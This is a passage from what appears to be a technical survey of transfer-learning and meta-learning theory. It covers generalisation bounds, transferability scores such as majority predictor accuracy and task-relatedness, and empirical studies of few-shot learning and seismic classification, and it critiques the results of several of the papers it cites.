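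Farid and Majumdar computed the bound for two small problems. In the first, each task is to classify points in a disc by whether they lie inside a circle, given ten labelled points. In the second, Mini-Wiki, each task is to assign a sentence to one of four Wikipedia articles, using logistic regression on a 50-number description of the sentence. They compared their bound with Amit and Meir's and with those of two other methods, each trained to minimise its own bound. The losses are cross-entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so they are not error rates.

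| Problem | Method | Bound | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Amit and Meir | 1.054 | 0.165 |
| Circles | Regularised MAML | 0.342 | 0.158 |
| Circles | Farid and Majumdar | 0.221 | 0.166 |
| Mini-Wiki, one example per class | Online-learning method | 0.664 | 0.409 |
| Mini-Wiki, one example per class | Regularised MAML | 0.740 | 0.392 |
| Mini-Wiki, one example per class | Farid and Majumdar | 0.500 | 0.392 |

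The bounds are good by the standards of the field. On the circles, the bound exceeds the test loss by only a third. But it does not track small changes in the loss. On Mini-Wiki, going from one to five examples per class left the test loss almost unchanged at 0.390, while the bound rose to 0.510. Computing all the networks and results took several weeks on rented cloud machines.

The bound was vacuous on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, partly because the KL divergence grows with the number of weights in a deep convolutional network. Like Amit and Meir's bound, it was still useful as a training objective. Farid and Majumdar multiplied its two penalty terms by adjustable factors, which gives up the guarantee, and tested the result on a version of Omniglot in which each character keeps the same label throughout meta-training. The network can then memorise the labels and ignore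 the examples it should adapt to, but the labels are shuffled at test time. With 20 classes and one example of each, plain MAML reached 23.4% accuracy and the penalised version 87.9%. Another method, which penalised only the KL divergence, reached 84.2%.

The 2025 multi-task method keeps the divergence small more directly, by training fewer weights. Its bounds for deep networks are non-vacuous.

### Ranking tasks by majority predictor accuracy

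Transferability measures are scores meant to predict how well transfer will work without carrying it out. Several come from a bound. One, majority predictor accuracy, requires only counting. Suppose the clinic runs its 200 photographs through the ImageNet network, which classifies 120 as oranges and 80 as bubbles. Of the oranges, 100 are healthy eyes, and of the bubbles, 50 are diseased. The best rule for turning these classes into diagnoses is to label every orange healthy and every bubble diseased. This is right for 150 of the 200 photographs, so the majority predictor accuracy is 0.75.

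Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Transfer Learning Using Majority Predictor Accuracy*, turned this into a theorem about a frozen representation with a new head. The rule "oranges are healthy, bubbles are diseased" errs on 25% of the sample. They assume that the head can do at least as well as this rule on the sample, with some margin to spare, which is plausible because the head sees all the features and the rule sees only the class. The target risk is then at most

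(1 − majority predictor accuracy) + a capacity term

The capacity term falls as 1/√m. It contains a measure of the distance between the weights and their starting values, and the product across layers of how much each layer can stretch its input. Nguyen and colleagues assume the term is close to zero for large samples rather than computing it, although such products can be very large for deep networks.

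They tested the score on 11,788 bird photographs labelled with yes/no attributes. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise one attribute, such as a curved bill, then froze its features and transferred them to 100 other attributes. Across four source attributes, the correlation between the score and accuracy after transfer ranged from 0.945 to 0.961.

These high correlations may have little to do with transfer. The score can never be lower than the share of the most common label, because the rule can always predict that label. If only 5% of birds have an attribute, the score is at least 0.95 for every source, and any sensible classifier is right about 95% of the time. When some attributes are much rarer than others, this alone produces a high correlation. A comparison with the share of the most common label would have shown how much the source adds. The test also ranked target tasks for a given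 source, while the clinic has one target and wants to rank sources.

### Ranking source models by task-relatedness

Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, did rank source models. The data behind a large pre-trained model is often unknown, so their bound compares the target with a reference task, such as ImageNet, for which the user has data. Three steps turn the reference task into something like the target. The first changes how common each reference class is, the second assigns reference classes to target labels, and the third applies an invertible linear map to the features. For the cross-entropy loss, the best target head of the kind they allow has a risk of at most

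reweighted reference loss + label mismatch + τ·W

Reweighting the reference loss can reduce the influence of irrelevant classes, so a poor score on bees need not matter if the target task is to classify cats and dogs. The label mismatch is the uncertainty about the target label that remains once the reference class is known. It is zero if lions are always labeled as cats and wolves as dogs, and ln 2 = 0.69 if every reference class splits evenly between two target labels. W is the Wasserstein distance between the transformed reference features and the target features, class by class, and τ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. Unlike the domain adaptation theorem, the bound allows the two tasks to have different labels.

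Mehra and colleagues describe the bound as tight because it is close to the actual loss. They tested CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with MNIST as the reference and two other sets of digits as targets. The actual loss was 2.02 and the bound 2.46 on USPS, and 2.20 and 2.48 on MNIST-M. But a model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30, so both bounds are vacuous. The actual losses are not much lower than 2.30, probably because the limit τ keeps the classifiers from making confident predictions.

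The measure did better as a predictor of transfer. Mehra and colleagues took five ResNets, three trained normally and two trained to resist small malicious changes to images, and fine-tuned each on three target tasks: classifying pet breeds, textures and aircraft types. The table shows how strongly three scores correlated with accuracy after fine-tuning. A perfect correlation would be −1 for task-relatedness and PACTran, whose lower scores predict better transfer, and +1 for LEEP. PACTran comes from a PAC-Bayes bound. LEEP compares the target labels with the class probabilities that the source network gives to target inputs, much like the majority predictor, which uses only the most likely class.

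| Target | Task-relatedness | PACTran | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | −0.77 | −0.82 | 0.80 |
| Textures | −0.97 | −0.85 | 0.96 |
| Aircraft | −0.72 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Average | −0.82 | −0.52 | 0.90 |

Task-relatedness worked fairly well on all three targets, while several other scores failed badly on at least one. LEEP, an older and simpler score, did better on average. Five models are too few for firm conclusions, since the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.77 with five points runs from −0.98 to +0.35.

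Because Wasserstein distances are slow to compute, Mehra and colleagues tested a substitute for the bound, replacing W with the differences between the means and covariances of the features. This took three or four minutes per model, compared with almost a day to fine-tune one. In a second version, they also replaced the target labels with labels predicted by the transformed reference classifier. The correlation hardly changed for pets (−0.76) and textures (−0.91) but weakened to −0.16 for aircraft. Predicted labels are useful only when the reference classifier already does well on the target, and the clinic can't check this without true labels.

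### Can a distance between datasets predict transfer?

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, argue that transfer depends on whether the pre-trained features can express the target, so distances between data distributions are the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the source labels are f(x) plus normal noise of variance σ², the target labels are g(x) plus the same noise, and the inputs have the same distribution in both tasks. The KL divergence between the tasks is then the mean squared difference between f and g, divided by 2σ². If g = −10·f, σ² = 0.04 and f has a mean square of 1, the divergence is 121/0.08, or about 1,500. Any features that express f also express g, because the head can multiply its weights by −10. The divergence between two tasks that share the same features can therefore be arbitrarily large.

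The same is true of the Wasserstein distance, which also grows with the scale of the labels. Tahir and colleagues state the theorem for a third distance, the Dudley metric, but that part can't be right. The Dudley metric is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a class whose values lie between −1 and 1, so it never exceeds 2.

They then work out exactly when transfer helps in a deep linear network. The source labels depend on one direction in a space of d inputs and the target labels on another, with an angle θ between them. Both functions have variance 1, and pre-training has unlimited data. Pre-training starts from weights close to zero, so the network ends up with a single feature, the source direction, as in the analysis by Shachaf and colleagues. With n target examples and γ = n/d, the average excess risks in the limit of large n and d are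 as follows:

- From scratch, the risk is (1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ) for γ below 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1.
- With the frozen feature, it is sin²θ, plus a small term that falls as 1/n.
- With fine-tuning, it is the risk from scratch plus (1 − γ)(1 − 2·cos θ) for γ below 1, and the same as from scratch for γ above 1.

The table gives values for d = 500 and σ = 0.2. A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1.

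| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen, θ = 30° | Fine-tuned, θ = 30° | Frozen, θ = 75° | Fine-tuned, θ = 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

With fewer examples than inputs, fine-tuning helps if the angle is below 60° and hurts if it is above. With more examples than inputs, the starting point no longer matters. At 30°, the frozen feature does much better than training from scratch when both have up to 400 examples, but much worse when both have 1,000.

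Measured transfer also depends on the baseline. Near γ = 1, training from scratch overfits the noise, and its risk rises sharply. With 490 examples, that risk is 1.98, while a frozen feature orthogonal to the target gives 1.00, the same as always predicting zero. An experimenter would therefore measure a large gain from a feature that contains no information about the target.

The argument against distances is also weaker in the linear model, where a divergence would rank several source tasks correctly. Both functions have the same variance, so the KL divergence is (1 − cos θ)/σ², which rises with the angle, as the risk after transfer does. A divergence is misleading when tasks differ in ways that a new head can undo, such as the scale or sign of the labels.

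Tahir and colleagues checked the frozen case with ReLU networks. The target was a network with 100 hidden units, and the source was the same network with some units removed. Transfer stopped helping roughly where they predicted, when the risk of training from scratch fell below the part of the target that the source features could not express. The prediction became more accurate with more target examples.

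Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, also looks at features and proposes replacing divergences with two numbers. The first, feature overlap, is the average share of a target feature vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the source features. The second, task complexity, is the entropy of the cluster sizes when the target features are clustered. The proposed bound is the sum of the source risk, a multiple of (1 − overlap), a multiple of the complexity and a PAC-Bayes term.

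The bound does not hold as printed. The proof gives the square root of (1 − overlap), but the paper replaces this with (1 − overlap), which is smaller. At an overlap of 0.75, the square root is 0.5, while (1 − overlap) is 0.25. The paper does not derive the complexity term, and Gao describes adding it as heuristic.

The experiment used BERT, a language model, on six pairs of English-language tasks. One, for example, went from judging whether two questions mean the same to judging whether one sentence implies another. Gao trained the model on the source task, tested it on the target without any target labels, and reports how much of the variation in target risk each measure explains (R²). Fitting the same straight lines to the six pairs of values printed in the paper gives a different picture:

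| Measure | R² reported | R² from the printed values |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Task complexity | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.14 |

On these values, the Wasserstein distance predicts the risk about as well as the two new measures, which contradicts the paper's main claim. Some of the complexity values are also impossible. The paper uses as many clusters as the target has labels, so for the two targets with two labels the entropy is at most 1 bit, but three of the four values for these targets lie between 1.04 and 1.18. The paper is therefore not good evidence for or against divergences.

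### How standard tests flatter few-shot learners

Researchers usually test a few-shot learner by pre-training it on some classes of a dataset and testing it on the others. The new tasks therefore come from nearly the same environment as the old ones, which closely matches the assumption of the meta-learning theorems. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, September 2026) measured how much this similarity helps. It used eight datasets, each as both a source and a target: four of handwritten characters or historical symbols, one of music notation, one of medical images and two of everyday photographs. It tested three standard few-shot methods, including prototypical networks, on tasks with 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 labelled examples per class.

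Compared with training on the few labelled examples alone, pre-training on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 points on average, and pre-training on a different dataset raised it by 23.75 points. The usual test pre-trains on the same dataset, so its results include a 9.66-point advantage that a clinic without related data would not get. The gap was only 2 to 3 points for the two sets of everyday photographs, but much larger for specialised images such as old Greek handwriting.

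Results varied widely between sources. On Omniglot, with 20 classes and five examples of each, pre-training on the dataset's own classes gave an accuracy of 61.7%. Pre-training on other datasets gave between 45.5% and 72.6%, so the best outside source did better than Omniglot itself. With 20 classes, outside sources reduced accuracy on everyday photographs, a case of negative transfer. Source labels mattered very little. The average gain was 27.97 points with labels and 27.71 when the pre-training task was to recognise altered copies of the same unlabelled image. Both figures include further fine-tuning on the target's few labelled examples.

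This fine-tuning made up for part of the shift. After pre-training on a different dataset, it added 3.8 points with one example per class and 10.2 with ten. After pre-training on the same dataset, it lost 0.5 points with one example and added 3.2 with ten. This fits the theory of fine-tuning, in which moving the weights is worth the extra labels it requires only if the weights learned from the source need correcting.

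Galan-Cuenca and colleagues cite the domain adaptation bound only as inspiration, since the theorem does not cover new classes. They also tested whether simple measures of similarity between datasets could pick a good source before pre-training. No single measure correlated above 0.365 with the gain in accuracy, and the best one, the average number of examples per class, hardly measures similarity. A combination of many measures reached 0.748, and the source it chose was typically 1.37 points worse than the best one. That result is probably too optimistic, because they picked the combination by its correlation with the observed gains. A fair test would choose the combination on some datasets and evaluate it on others.

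### Meta-learning against ordinary training on shifted data

Even if the new tasks differ from the old ones, meta-learning is worth its extra complexity only if it outperforms the simpler approach of pooling all the source data, training one network in the ordinary way and fine-tuning it. *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (Myren, Parikh and Klein, January 2026) compared the two on the task of deciding whether a five-second recording of ground motion contains a seismic event, such as an earthquake.

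They simulated the events and added them to real background noise at a fifth of the noise's strength. Five simulator settings with three levels each gave 243 tasks, with 420 recordings per task. To make sure the test tasks differed from the training tasks, they trained one network per task, grouped the tasks by the similarity of the networks' internal features, and held out a cluster of 102 tasks for testing. Networks trained on the other 141 tasks did markedly worse on the held-out tasks. A second test set contained 35 tasks built from real earthquake recordings.

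Myren and colleagues trained two meta-learners, Reptile and a version of MAML that leaves out second derivatives. They compared these with ordinary training followed by fine-tuning, and with a separate network trained from scratch on each test task. All methods used the same architectures and, where possible, the same training settings. They varied the network size (four sizes), the amount of source data and the number of labelled examples for adaptation, with up to 20 steps of fine-tuning.

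Meta-learning usually adapted faster and more steadily, and overfitted less, when data was scarce or the network was small. As the data and the networks grew, this advantage shrank until ordinary training with fine-tuning did about as well. With plenty of data and a large network, training from scratch was sometimes best. In the rates of Chua and colleagues, preparing for adaptation likewise helps when there are few target labels, and the benefit fades as labels accumulate. The experiment does not test those rates, which concern a different objective and much simpler models.

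Myren and colleagues also tried giving more weight to diverse tasks during meta-training, but this helped only when it favoured tasks that resembled the test tasks. We would expect this from the diversity condition of Tripuraneni and colleagues, which requires only the variety needed for the new task.
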